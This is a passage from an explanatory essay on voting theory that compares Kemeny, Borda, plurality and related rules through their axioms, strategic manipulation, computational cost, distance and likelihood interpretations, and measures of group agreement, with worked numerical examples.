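In the South, b is the Condorcet winner. If b is also among the winners in the North, then by reinforcement b must be the only winner overall. But among all nine voters a beats both b and c by 5 to 4, so a is the Condorcet winner. Therefore b can't be a winner in the North. We can rule out a and c there in the same way by relabelling the southern ballots, which leaves the North with no winner.

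Kemeny avoids this contradiction because it returns rankings. In the North, abc, bca and cab tie as Kemeny rankings, while in the South the only Kemeny ranking is bac. The two districts share a winning issue but no winning ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not constrain the pooled result. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement for rankings, and a version of Condorcet's principle. Chebotarev and Shamis (2006), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, summarise the last condition as requiring adjacent issues in the collective ranking to follow the majority.

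We can have both reinforcement and majority rule if we need a collective ranking, but we have to choose between them if we need a winner or a score for each issue. For example, if a service publishes only the top of a Kemeny ranking, a proposal that comes first in both halves of the country may not come first overall.

*Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) describes a family of rules that includes both Kemeny's rule and the scoring rules. Each voter gives points to pairs of issues, and the number of points can depend on where the voter ranks each of the two. The score of a collective ranking is the sum of the points for all the pairs it contains, and the ranking with the highest score wins. This method is Kemeny's rule if every pair gets the same number of points, and a scoring rule if each pair gets the difference between the points assigned to its two positions.

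When comparing two candidates, Kemeny counts every voter equally, whereas Borda weights each voter by the number of places between the candidates. In the running profile, six voters prefer b to a and five prefer a to b, so b leads by 1 under Kemeny. Under Borda, a gets 8 points, because the two abc voters rank it one place above b and the three acb voters rank it two places above. Candidate b gets 10 points, because the four bca voters rank it two places above a and the two cba voters rank it one place above, so b leads by 2.

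Lederer proves that six axioms characterise the whole family: anonymity, neutrality, continuity, a weak form of faithfulness, reinforcement for rankings, and an axiom about shorter lists of issues. The last requires that if some issues are adjacent in a winning ranking, their order is still a winning ranking when only those issues are on the list. Extending this requirement to any selection of issues, adjacent or not, gives the scoring rules. Adding instead the requirement that the result depend only on how voters rank the issues on the list gives Kemeny's rule.

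His example has seven voters and four issues.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | abcd |
| 2 | bcda |
| 2 | cdab |

Suppose d isn't available, and we want a ranking of a, b and c. The Borda scores on the full ballots are 11 for a, 12 for b and 13 for c, so Borda ranks them cba. Majorities prefer a to b by 5 to 2, b to c by 5 to 2, and c to a by 4 to 3. Kemeny's rule goes against the smallest majority, c over a, and returns abc, the reverse of the Borda ranking.

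Each result has a weakness. If b also becomes unavailable, Kemeny switches to putting c above a, because the 4 to 3 majority is now the only one that counts. Borda keeps c above a, but its order depends on where the voters placed d, which isn't on the list.

The rules can agree when opinion has a clear centre. Voters show *pairwise consensus* around a central ranking if, whenever one ranking is closer to the centre than another, its total swap distance to the voters is no greater than the other's. According to *Pairwise consensus and the Borda rule* (2022), the Borda ranking then matches the central ranking, and Borda is the only scoring rule that always selects the central ranking's top issue. This favours Borda if one already thinks of agreement in terms of pairs.

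### Spoilers, clones and strength of feeling

Borda's dependence on d violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether that is a fault is the subject of Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The best reason for Arrow's condition, in his view, is that it rules out spoilers. He gives an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
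|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the middle group moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win with 60% of first-place votes. Rubio is a spoiler because he takes first-place votes from Kasich but cannot win himself.

Maskin argues that a weaker condition can prevent this. If every voter keeps the same order of x and y in two profiles, with the same number of candidates between them, then the collective order of x and y must also stay the same. Moving Rubio from the top of a ballot to the bottom doesn't change the number of candidates between Kasich and Trump, so it can't change which of them is ahead.

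He then proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition along with anonymity, neutrality, unrestricted profiles, a requirement that extra support helps an issue, and a very weak form of reinforcement. In one part of the proof, equal numbers of voters hold the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. By symmetry, x and y tie. Two thirds of the voters put x directly above y, and one third put y two places above x. Under Maskin's condition, nothing else about the ballots affects how x and y compare. So one voter who puts y two places above x exactly balances two voters who put x one place above y, as happens under Borda.

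Maskin argues that the size of the gap matters because it gives some evidence of how strongly a voter feels, though not a direct measure. If a voter ranks z between x and y, an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three should expect a larger difference in how much the voter values x and y than if z is ranked above or below both.

Borda can override a majority because it counts how far apart voters rank two candidates. Suppose 55% of voters rank the candidates yxz and 45% rank them xzy. Per hundred voters, Borda gives x 145 points and y 110, so x wins even though more than half the voters put y first. If the 45% had ranked them xyz instead, y would win by 155 to 145. A defender of Borda can say that x is everyone's first or second choice, while almost half the voters put y last. A defender of majority rule can reply that a majority prefers y, and that a guess about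 how strongly voters feel is a poor reason to overrule it.

The argument from intensity is weakest when issues resemble one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same seven ballots as Lederer to show how Borda violates Arrow's condition. The ballots are also an example of the effect of *clones*, issues that every voter ranks next to each other. Every voter ranks issue d directly below c. Without d, the ballots are 3 abc, 2 bca and 2 cab, and the Borda scores are 8 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c. Adding d moves c from last place to first.

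Maskin's condition allows this, because adding d puts more issues between c and a on some ballots. But his justification for the condition assumes an observer who can't tell the issues apart in advance, so it doesn't apply when the observer knows that d is a copy of c. If a service lets people submit their own proposals, supporters of c can raise its Borda score by adding near-duplicates of it, without changing anyone's opinion.

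Clones affect Kemeny less than Borda, but they can still change its ranking. With d, a clone of c, on the list, Kemeny still puts a first, b second and c third. With three clones of c instead of one, the majority for c over a would count four times, and Kemeny would put b first. If the majorities don't form a cycle, adding clones can't change how Kemeny orders the original issues. Plurality has the opposite problem to Borda, since clones can split an issue's first places.

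### Voting strategically

If gaps on a ballot count as evidence of strong feeling, voters can exaggerate their feelings by misreporting their rankings. In the example with 55% and 45%, suppose the smaller group's true ranking is xyz. If everyone votes sincerely, y wins, but the smaller group can make x win by pretending to prefer z to y. This is usually called *burying*, and it is the standard complaint about Borda.

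Burying can backfire. In the running profile, the two cba voters might try to help c by moving b to last place and voting cab. If one of them does, all three issues tie with 11 points. If both do, their least preferred issue, a, wins with 12 points to c's 11 and b's 10. The three acb voters have a safer option. If two of them vote cab, c wins with 13 points to b's 12, and they prefer c to b.

That second trick doesn't work against a majority-based rule. The acb voters already rank a and c above b, so they can't reduce b's majorities any further. But burying can create a cycle. If both cba voters switch to cab, a beats b by 7 to 4, b beats c by 6 to 5 and c beats a by 6 to 5. The rankings abc and cab then tie under Kemeny's rule, so the two voters have given up a certain win for b, their second choice, and the winner could be either c, their first choice, or a, their last.

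No rule removes the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows, roughly, that with three or more possible winners, any non-dictatorial rule that always names a single winner sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) proves a counterpart for collective rankings, where voters want the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking in swap distance. With four or more issues, no anonymous rule both respects unanimous preferences and ensures that voters never gain by lying.

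So the rules differ in how susceptible they are to manipulation. Saari found that among scoring rules, Borda has the fewest profiles in which a small share of voters can manipulate the result. This weakens the case for preferring plurality on these grounds, but it doesn't settle the comparison with Kemeny. Strategic voting is likely to matter less in an opinion survey than in an election, because respondents usually have less to gain from the result.

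Majority-based rules have a different incentive problem. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more issues, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has profiles in which some voters would get a better result by staying at home. Scoring rules that break ties in a fixed order don't have this problem. A ballot never gives an issue more points than one its voter prefers, so adding the ballot can't replace the winner with an issue that voter likes less.

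### The cost of computing Kemeny

A Borda ranking is quick to calculate even for thousands of issues. A computer can find the Kemeny ranking of ten issues by checking every possible ranking, but twenty issues have more than two billion billion rankings.

If the majorities are strict and form no cycle, the Kemeny ranking is the majority ranking. Otherwise we can compute it by building up from smaller sets of issues, because the best order for the issues at the top doesn't depend on the order of those below them. Twenty issues require about a million sets, which a computer can handle easily, but a hundred issues require far too many.

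A much better method for the hardest cases may not exist. Finding a Kemeny ranking is *NP-hard*, which means that a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the input size would also give such a method for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem is trivial with two voters, because either voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking, but a proof found by an AI system in July 2026 established that it is NP-hard with three.

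Some researchers had also derived specific lower limits on running times from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve a standard logic problem. Those limits lost their support in October 2026, when an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

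Kemeny rankings are hard to compute in the worst case, but a service with a few dozen proposals can often find an exact answer with good software. Instability may be a bigger problem for a published ranking. In *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, Lederer cites an example in which a small change to the ballots almost reverses the Kemeny ranking. He also objects that Kemeny can neglect sizeable minorities, and proposes methods that repeatedly remove a winner or a loser as serious alternatives.

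He argues that these methods share most of Kemeny's axioms. They satisfy a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, which applies only when all of one group's winning rankings are also winning rankings for the other group. Instant-runoff voting, for instance, is the only rule that combines this with anonymity, neutrality, continuity and two further conditions. The first is that deleting the last issue in the collective ranking leaves the order of the rest unchanged. The second is *minority protection*, which requires that an issue put first by more than 1/m of the voters does not come last.

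In the running profile, 5 of the 11 voters rank a first, yet both Borda and Kemeny put it last. Instant-runoff voting gives the ranking bac, which protects a's supporters by placing a above c. But the other 6 voters all rank a last, so a majority prefers c to a.

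## What kind of disagreement does each rule minimise?

Another way to defend a rule, called *distance rationalisation*, is to show that it picks the issue the voters are closest to agreeing on. This requires a definition of *consensus*, a situation in which nobody could dispute which issue should win, and a measure of the distance between two profiles. The winner is the issue whose consensus is nearest to the actual ballots. *Distance Rationalizability of Scoring Rules* (Can, 2015) credits Nitzan with the first example, a "Closeness to Unanimity Procedure" from 1981.

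### The nearest unanimous first choice

Suppose that consensus on an issue means that every voter ranks it first, whatever they think of the others. We can measure the distance to this consensus by the number of swaps of neighbouring issues needed to reach it. For the eleven voters:

- b needs no swaps on the four bca ballots, one on each of the two abc and two cba ballots, and two on each of the three acb ballots, which makes 10.
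- c needs none on the two cba ballots, one on each of the three acb and four bca ballots, and two on each of the two abc ballots, which makes 11.
- a needs none on the five ballots that put it first and two on each of the other six, which makes 12.

So b is nearest to being everyone's first choice. It is also the Borda winner, and the two methods always agree. On each ballot, the number of swaps an issue needs to reach the top is the number of issues above it, and its Borda points are the number of issues below it. These add up to m − 1, so an issue's Borda score is the largest possible score minus its total number of swaps. For b, that is 22 − 10 = 12.

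Now suppose we count the ballots that would have to change, however large the change. Issue a needs changes to 6 ballots, b to 7 and c to 9, so a wins. This is plurality, because the ballots that have to change are those that don't already put the issue first.

We can get any other scoring rule by weighting the swaps. If moving an issue up from place k to place k − 1 has weight sₖ₋₁ − sₖ, then the weighted count of swaps needed to make x everyone's first choice is n·s₁ − total(x), where n is the number of voters. Only the move into first place has any weight under plurality, and only the move out of last place does under veto. The weighted counts under veto are 6 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, so c wins.

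*Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2015) builds on earlier work by Lerer and Nitzan and proves that scoring rules are the only rules we can get in this way, under three conditions. The distance between profiles must be the sum of the distances between individual ballots, it must treat all issues alike, and raising an issue to the top from a higher place must never add more distance than raising it from a lower one. The paper allows different ballots to be at distance zero, which veto requires because swapping first and second place adds no distance under that rule.

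Their theorem supports scoring rules as a family, but it doesn't help us choose between Borda and plurality. To decide how many points a second place deserves, we now have to decide how far a voter who ranks an issue second is from ranking it first.

### Other kinds of consensus

We can also keep measuring disagreement in swaps but change the definition of consensus. The table shows how many swaps each issue needs in the running profile.

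| Consensus on an issue | a | b | c | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every voter puts it first | 12 | 10 | 11 | Borda |
| More than half the voters put it first | 2 | 2 | 4 | Majority version of Borda |
| It beats every other issue by majority | 2 | 0 | 1 | Dodgson |
| All voters hold the same ranking, with it on top | 17 | 15 | 16 | Kemeny |

Elkind and colleagues introduce the rule in the second row, which adds up only the best six of an issue's eleven Borda scores. Under this rule a ties with b, although six voters put a last, because five of those six last-place scores are left out. The rule in the third row is named after Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll.

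A third choice is how to combine the ballots. If we take the largest number of swaps on any one ballot instead of the sum, all three issues tie at 2, because each is last on somebody's ballot. This rule gives priority to the least satisfied voter.

The same rule can also come from more than one distance. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of social rules*, note that Borda results from counting swaps and from *Spearman's footrule*, which adds up how many places each issue has moved. When the aim is only to put x first, the footrule distance is always twice the number of swaps. The two distances are no longer proportional when the aim is for everyone to hold the same ranking, and the footrule then gives a different rule from Kemeny's. So we can't infer which distance someone has in mind from their use of Borda.

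### Swaps or squared differences

Borda can also produce a whole ranking, which minimises the sum of the squared differences in position, whereas Kemeny's ranking minimises the total number of swaps.

To see why, let r(x) be the position of x in the collective ranking and rᵢ(x) its position on voter i's ballot. We want to minimise the sum, over all voters and issues, of

(rᵢ(x) − r(x))² = rᵢ(x)² + r(x)² − 2·rᵢ(x)·r(x)

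Every ranking uses each position from 1 to m exactly once, so the squared terms add up to the same number whichever collective ranking we choose, and only the last term matters. Let R(x) be the sum of x's positions on all the ballots. We need to maximise the sum of r(x)·R(x), which we do by giving the largest r to the issue with the largest R. The issue with the lowest sum of positions, which has the highest Borda score, therefore comes first.

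For the eleven voters, the sums of positions are 21 for b, 22 for c and 23 for a. The ranking bca has a total squared difference of 40, and the other five rankings have between 42 and 48. Kemeny also returns bca. But the two rules return different rankings for the seven voters in Lederer's example, of whom three rank abcd, two bcda and two cdab.

| Collective ranking | Swaps | Squared differences |
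|---|---|---|
| abcd (Kemeny) | 14 | 56 |
| cbad (Borda) | 19 | 48 |

Because differences are squared, moving an issue three places adds 9 to the total, while moving three issues one place each adds only 3. Putting a first places two voters' last choice at the top, which adds 18. Borda avoids this by putting a third, but its ranking disagrees with the voters over more pairs. Someone who thinks a large displacement is much worse than a few small ones has a reason to prefer Borda, and someone who thinks every contradicted pair matters equally has a reason to prefer Kemeny.

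### A distance for almost any rule

Minimising a distance does not justify a rule unless there are limits on which distances are allowed. Suppose a silly rule elects an issue if everyone puts it first, and otherwise elects c. Suppose also that the distance between two different profiles is 1 if the rule elects the same issue in both, and 2 otherwise. This satisfies the usual conditions for a distance, including the triangle inequality, since 1 + 1 is at least 2. The running profile is then at distance 1 from a profile where everyone puts c first and at distance 2 from any profile where everyone puts a or b first, so c is the "nearest" unanimous winner.

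Campbell and Nitzan proved in 1986 that a construction of this kind works for almost any rule. The main requirement is that the rule elects only the consensus winner whenever there is one. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) points out that such distances are flawed because they measure how different the outcomes are rather than how different the elections are.

Elkind and colleagues respond by requiring the distance between profiles to be built from distances between individual ballots. They show that no reasonable distance of this kind produces instant-runoff voting for any of the four types of consensus in the table above. But this requirement allows every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second, as well as Kemeny's and Dodgson's rules, so anyone who uses a particular distance still has to justify it.

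Boutilier and Procaccia (2012), in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, try to provide one by linking distance to a benefit for society. They imagine a group that chooses an issue in each of many periods. In each period, the group gains one point for every voter who currently ranks the chosen issue first. Voters who don't may come round to it, and the more distant their ballot, the less likely they are to do so in any given period. Future points count for less, by a factor γ per period. If the probabilities of coming round have the right form, then choosing x in every period is worth

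n/(1 − γ) − (the distance from the ballots to unanimity on x)

The first term is what the group would get if everyone agreed from the start, so the distance is the satisfaction lost while waiting for voters to change their minds.

With γ = 0.9 and swaps as the distance, b is worth 110 − 10 = 100 points, c is worth 99 and a is worth 98. These values assume that a voter who ranks the chosen issue second comes round after one period, and that a voter who ranks it last has a 44% chance of coming round in each period. Plurality requires both voters to come round after one period, which seems less plausible. This gives Borda some advantage, at least if one accepts the other assumptions. But Boutilier and Procaccia chose the probabilities to produce the distance they wanted, and they call their results "a proof of concept". Voters may also never come round to an issue they dislike.

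### Does the choice of rule matter on average?

Most rules may do about equally well on most distances, even if we can't agree on which distance to use. Bednay, Fleiner and Tasnádi prove a result of this kind in *An indifference result for social choice rules in large societies* (*European Journal of Operational Research*, 2024). Under certain conditions, as the number of voters grows, the expected average distance between the collective ranking and the voters' rankings approaches the same value for every rule that ignores who cast which ballot.

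The number of issues must be fixed, and voters must form their rankings independently of one another. In addition, every fixed ranking must be equally far, on average, from the voters' rankings. Either of the following is enough to ensure this:

- All rankings are equally likely, and the distance treats all issues alike, as the swap distance does.
- Each issue is equally likely to appear in each position, and the distance depends only on differences in position, as the footrule and squared differences do.

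The result is easiest to see when all rankings are equally likely. By the law of large numbers, each ranking then gets nearly the same share of the votes when there are many voters, so every possible collective ranking is about equally far from the ballots. With three issues, this distance is about 1.5 swaps per voter. A rule that always returns abc, whatever the ballots, therefore does about as well as Kemeny.

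Bednay and colleagues suggest that we could read their result as favouring plurality, because plurality is simple. By that reasoning, the result would favour even more strongly the rule that ignores the ballots, which is simpler still. The result has little bearing on groups in which some opinions are more common than others. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of holding abc and an 8% chance of holding each of the other five rankings. For a large group, Kemeny and Borda then average about 0.72 swaps per voter, while a rule that always returns cba averages 2.28. The more general theorem by Bednay and colleagues covers such cases, but it establishes only that every rule's average lies between those of the best and worst fixed rankings.

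They are wrong to say that the result also covers another standard model, where every way of dividing the voters among the rankings is equally likely. With two issues and many voters, the share who prefer a to b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so majority rule goes against a quarter of the voters on average, while a fixed ranking goes against half. The theorem doesn't apply because voters in this model are not independent. If the first hundred voters mostly prefer a, the next one probably does too.

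### Rankings as evidence of a true order

So far, distance has measured how much voters would have to give up. In an older interpretation, it measures how many mistakes they have made. Voters in medieval church elections believed that God knew who the best candidate was, and that the election should reveal it. This view influenced Condorcet, who assumed that there is a correct ranking and that voters see it imperfectly.

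*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out the simplest case, in which there are two issues and each voter independently picks the better one with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. The *likelihood* of an answer is the probability of getting the actual ballots if that answer is correct, and the *maximum likelihood estimate* is the answer with the highest likelihood. If six voters prefer b to a and five prefer a to b, the likelihood is p⁶(1 − p)⁵ if b is better and p⁵(1 − p)⁶ if a is better. The first is larger, so the estimate is b, the majority's choice. But the evidence is weak, since with p = 0.6 the likelihood of b is only 1.5 times that of a.

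With more issues, Condorcet assumed that voters judge each pair correctly with probability p. Each pair that a ballot gets wrong multiplies its probability by (1 − p)/p, so the likelihood of a ranking is proportional to

((1 − p)/p)^(total swap distance to the ballots)

Since (1 − p)/p is less than 1, the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total swap distance, which is the Kemeny ranking. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates. Young found the general solution two centuries later and showed that it is the rule John Kemeny had proposed in the meantime.

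For the eleven voters, the estimate is bca for any p above 1/2. If p is 0.6 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, bca has only a 28% probability of being correct, and b has a 47% probability of being the best issue, compared with 32% for c and 21% for a.

The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the issue that is most likely to be best. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, Kemeny returns abc for every p above 1/2, but if p is below about 0.515, b is more likely than a to be the best issue. To find the probability that x is best, we add up the likelihoods of all the rankings with x on top. When p is close to 1/2, each extra disagreement with the ballots lowers a ranking's likelihood by almost the same small amount, so the issue most likely to be best is the one whose rankings have the fewest disagreements on average. Disagreements about pairs that don't include x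 average out to the same number for every x, so only pairs that include x matter. The number of disagreements about those pairs is the number of swaps needed to bring x to the top of every ballot, which Borda minimises. So under the same model of error, Kemeny finds the most likely ranking, but Borda finds the issue most likely to be best when voters are barely better than chance.

### Which rules can be estimates?

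Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, start from a voting rule and ask whether its result is the maximum likelihood estimate under some model of voters' mistakes. They assume that voters make their mistakes independently and all follow the same model.

Every scoring rule is a maximum likelihood estimator of the best issue under some model of how ballots are cast. Suppose that x is the best issue, and let the probability of a ballot that puts x in place k be proportional to 2 to the power sₖ, where sₖ is the score for place k. Multiplying these probabilities over all the ballots gives a likelihood proportional to 2 to the power of x's total score, so the issue with the highest score has the highest likelihood. For three issues, the models are as follows.

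| Rule | Best issue first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Borda | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Veto | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Replacing 2 with any other number above 1 would change the probabilities but not the rule. We can judge each rule by whether its model is realistic. Plurality is appropriate if voters who fail to recognise the best issue are as likely to put it last as second. Veto is appropriate if voters can tell that the best issue isn't the worst but can't otherwise tell where it belongs. Borda's model seems to better describe people who make small mistakes more often than large ones.

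Other rules fail because they lack a form of reinforcement. If two groups of voters each give the same estimate, the combined group must give it too, because the likelihood for the combined group is the product of the likelihoods for the two groups. Instant-runoff voting fails this test when we use it to choose a winner:

| Group | Ballots | Eliminated first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 abc, 6 bac, 3 cab | c | a, by 7 to 6 |
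| South | 4 acb, 6 cab, 3 bac | b | a, by 7 to 6 |

When the two groups are combined, a has 8 first places and b and c have 9 each, so a is eliminated first. But instant-runoff voting passes when it is used to produce a ranking, and in this example it gives the two groups different rankings (abc for North and acb for South). Copeland's rule fails both for choosing a winner and for producing a ranking.

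This restriction depends on the assumption that voters make their mistakes independently. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without this assumption, any rule can be a maximum likelihood estimate, because we can give probability zero to every profile on which the rule would get the wrong answer. This is the same kind of trick as the artificial distance for the silly rule.

The two approaches often give the same result. If the probability of a ballot falls by a constant factor with each unit of distance from the true ranking, the ranking that minimises total distance also maximises likelihood. *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) gives general conditions under which the two interpretations of a rule coincide.

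### When there is no true order

The same calculation may be interpreted in different ways, and the choice of interpretation matters. Conitzer and Sandholm contrast two views of voting. In the first, preferences are personal and a vote is meant to find a good compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better and votes are evidence of which. They adopt the second view and give document selection as an example of where it fits well.

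The assumption of a true ranking suits many public questions badly. When residents rank a park, a clinic and a new road, some of their disagreement may be about facts, such as how many people would use each one. But a parent and a commuter can agree on all the facts and still rank the projects differently because they want different things. Neither ranking is then right or wrong, so the probability p has no meaning. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, warning that assuming a true ranking "may be fundamentally flawed" where people have legitimate differences of opinion.

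The mistake becomes more serious as the group grows. Suppose that 600 people hold abc and 500 hold cba. With p = 0.6, Condorcet's model gives odds of more than 10⁵² to 1 in favour of abc over cba. Under the model, it is therefore almost certain that the 500 got every pair wrong. If the two groups simply have different values, asking more people gives us a better estimate of each group's size but doesn't bring us closer to a correct ranking.

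Kemeny's rule still returns abc for these 1,100 people. This ranking is defensible because it contradicts the fewest of their opinions about pairs, 1,500 out of 3,300 (45%). In the statistical interpretation, that 45% is error, and a larger sample would let us ignore it. In the distance interpretation, it is the disagreement that remains after choosing the best compromise, which is why some researchers use average distance to measure how much a group agrees.

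## How much does a group agree, and where does the rule enter the measure?

A measure of overall agreement turns a profile into one number, so we can compare two groups, or the same group before and after a debate. Most of these measures contain an aggregation rule, although it isn't always obvious from the definition.

### The spread of Borda scores

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the best-known measure, *Kendall's W*, in 1939. It is based on the sum of each issue's positions across all the ballots. These sums are furthest apart when everyone holds the same ranking, and equal when each issue's high and low positions offset each other to give the same total. W is the actual spread of the sums divided by the largest possible spread, so it runs from 0 to 1.

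For the eleven voters, the sums are 23 for a, 21 for b and 22 for c. They differ from their average by 1, −1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. If all eleven voters held the same ranking, the sums would be 11, 22 and 33, and the squared differences would add up to 242. W is therefore 2/242, or about 0.008. The general formula is

W = 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

where S is the sum of squared differences, n the number of voters and m the number of issues. Here it gives 24/2904, which is the same value.

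W uses the Borda rule implicitly, because an issue's Borda score is n·m minus its sum of positions, so the Borda scores have exactly the same spread as the sums. To see how much the choice of rule matters, we can assign different points to the positions and again divide the spread of the totals by the spread they would have if everyone agreed.

| Rule | Totals for a, b, c | Spread | Spread if unanimous | Ratio |
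|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5, 4, 2 | 4.67 | 80.67 | 0.058 |
| Borda | 10, 12, 11 | 2 | 242 | 0.008 |
| Veto | 5, 8, 9 | 8.67 | 80.67 | 0.107 |

All three values are low, but the veto version is thirteen times the Borda version. The veto totals are further apart because six voters put *a* last and only two put *c* last. Under Borda, *a*'s five first places partly offset this.

W can also be 0 when voters agree on quite a lot. If three voters rank the issues abc, bca and cab, every issue has the same sum of positions, so W is 0. Yet for every pair of issues, two of the three voters agree on the order.

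### The size of the majorities

The *agreement index* is instead based on the difference, for each pair of issues, between the number of voters who prefer one and the number who prefer the other, as a share of all voters. The index is the average of these shares over all pairs. It is 1 if everyone holds the same ranking and 0 if every pair splits the voters evenly.

In the running profile every pair splits 6 to 5, so the index is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is the lowest value possible for eleven voters, because they can't split evenly. For the three voters in the cycle, the index is 1/3.

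This definition doesn't mention a rule, but the index is closely related to Kemeny's. If the majorities form no cycle, then

agreement index = 1 − 2K / (n × number of pairs)

where K is the total swap distance from the voters to the Kemeny ranking. To prove this, let q be the number of voters in the minority on some pair. The majority has n − q voters, so the margin is n − 2q, and as a share of the voters it is 1 − 2q/n. Averaging over all pairs gives 1 minus 2/n times the average of q. When there is no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows the majority on every pair, so the voters who disagree with it on a pair are exactly the minority. K is therefore the sum of the q's, which gives the formula. For the eleven voters K is 15 and there are 33 opinions about pairs, so the index is 1 − 30/33 = 1/11.

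When the majorities form a cycle, the two sides of the formula differ. The thirteen voters from Condorcet's cycle split 7 to 6 on every pair, so their agreement index is 1/13. But K is 19, one more than the total number of minority opinions, so the right-hand side is only 1/39. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, prove that the formula always holds if we replace the Kemeny ranking with the majority relation, which records who wins each pair. The agreement index therefore measures how far voters are from the majority's opinions, even when those opinions can't be combined into a ranking.

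### Distance from the group's ranking

The rule's role is easiest to see in measures of how far voters are from the group's compromise ranking. *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, by Hashemi and Endriss, defines a family of such measures. Each uses a chosen rule to find the compromise ranking, then adds up the swap distances from the voters' rankings to it. Dividing the sum by the number of voters gives an average, which is easier to compare between groups.

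| Rule | Group's ranking | Total swaps | Average per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | bca | 15 | 15/11 ≈ 1.36 |
| Veto | cba | 16 | 16/11 ≈ 1.45 |
| Plurality | abc | 17 | 17/11 ≈ 1.55 |

The ballots are the same in each row, so the differences come entirely from the rule. There are three pairs of issues, so voters who disagreed with the group's ranking on half of them, on average, would be an average of 1.5 swaps away. The average under plurality is higher, so the reverse of the group's ranking would be closer to the voters' rankings on average.

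Any excess over the Kemeny ranking's total reflects a poor fit between the rule and the measure, not extra disagreement among the voters. The excess is small here but can be large. The rankings of Lederer's seven voters are on average 2 swaps from the Kemeny ranking and 2.7 from the Borda ranking. Reporting the Borda figure would overstate the disagreement by more than a third, if swaps are the right way to count it.

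Plurality has a more basic problem. Hashemi and Endriss require a measure of diversity to be zero when everyone holds the same ranking, and they point out that plurality fails this test. If all eleven voters held abc, b and c would tie with no first places, so the group's result would differ from every ballot. Veto fails too, because a and b would tie with no last places.

Hashemi and Endriss also allow the largest distance in place of the sum. In the running profile, each of the three rankings in the table has its exact reverse on at least one ballot, so the largest distance is 3 whichever rule is used. But it would also be 3 if only one voter in a million submitted the reverse ranking.

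Alcantud, de Andrés Calle and Cascón, in *Consensus and the Act of Voting*, argue that a measure of agreement should include a decision rule. If a large group needs unanimity to make a decision, and all but one of its members want the same thing, most measures would show near-perfect agreement, but the group can't act on it. To know how satisfied people will be with a decision, we need to know how they will make it.

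Alcantud and colleagues measure consensus as the share of all the voters' opinions about pairs that match the group's ranking. For the eleven voters it is 18/33 with either Borda or Copeland, since both give bca. The Borda version behaves better when groups merge. If two groups have the same Borda ranking, the combined group's consensus always lies between their separate values. The proof works because pooling two such groups leaves the Borda ranking unchanged, which Copeland doesn't guarantee.

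However, both versions can fall when a voter joins the majority. Suppose three voters hold acb, bca and abc. The Borda ranking is abc, and six of the nine opinions match it. If the first voter switches to abc, everyone prefers b to c, but a and b now tie in the Borda scores. No voter is indifferent between a and b, so none of their opinions about that pair match the group's result, and consensus falls from 6/9 to 5/9. The agreement index rises from 3/9 to 5/9, which shows that a change in the group's result can hide a change in the voters' opinions. Counting a tied pair as half a match would fix this example, and consensus would rise to 6.5/9.

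### What axioms say about cohesiveness

The axiomatic method from voting theory can also be applied to these measures. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, use *cohesiveness* to mean the similarity of a group's rankings. They begin with four axioms. Two are the familiar anonymity and neutrality, so relabelling the voters or the issues doesn't change the number. The others are:

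- **Independence:** when a voter swaps two neighbouring issues, the effect on cohesiveness depends only on how the voters rank those two issues.
- **Monotonicity:** if the voters agree about every other pair, a voter who joins the majority on the remaining pair increases cohesiveness.

A measure satisfies all four conditions if and only if it gives each pair of issues a value that rises with the size of the majority, and averages these values over all pairs. So if one group has a larger majority on every pair than another group of the same size, every such measure gives it a higher score.

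The values themselves are still open, so Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz add three more conditions. Copying every ballot the same number of times must not change the result, the measure must be able to reach both 0 and 1, and if several voters join a majority one after another, the effect must change by equal steps. Only one type of formula remains. If u is the margin on a pair as a share of the voters, the pair's value is

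g·u + (1 − g)·u²

where g is a number between 0 and 2. Setting g = 1 gives the agreement index. For the eleven voters, u is 1/11 on every pair, so cohesiveness is 0.008 when g = 0, 0.091 when g = 1, and 0.174 when g = 2. Even after all these conditions, the largest permitted value is 21 times the smallest.

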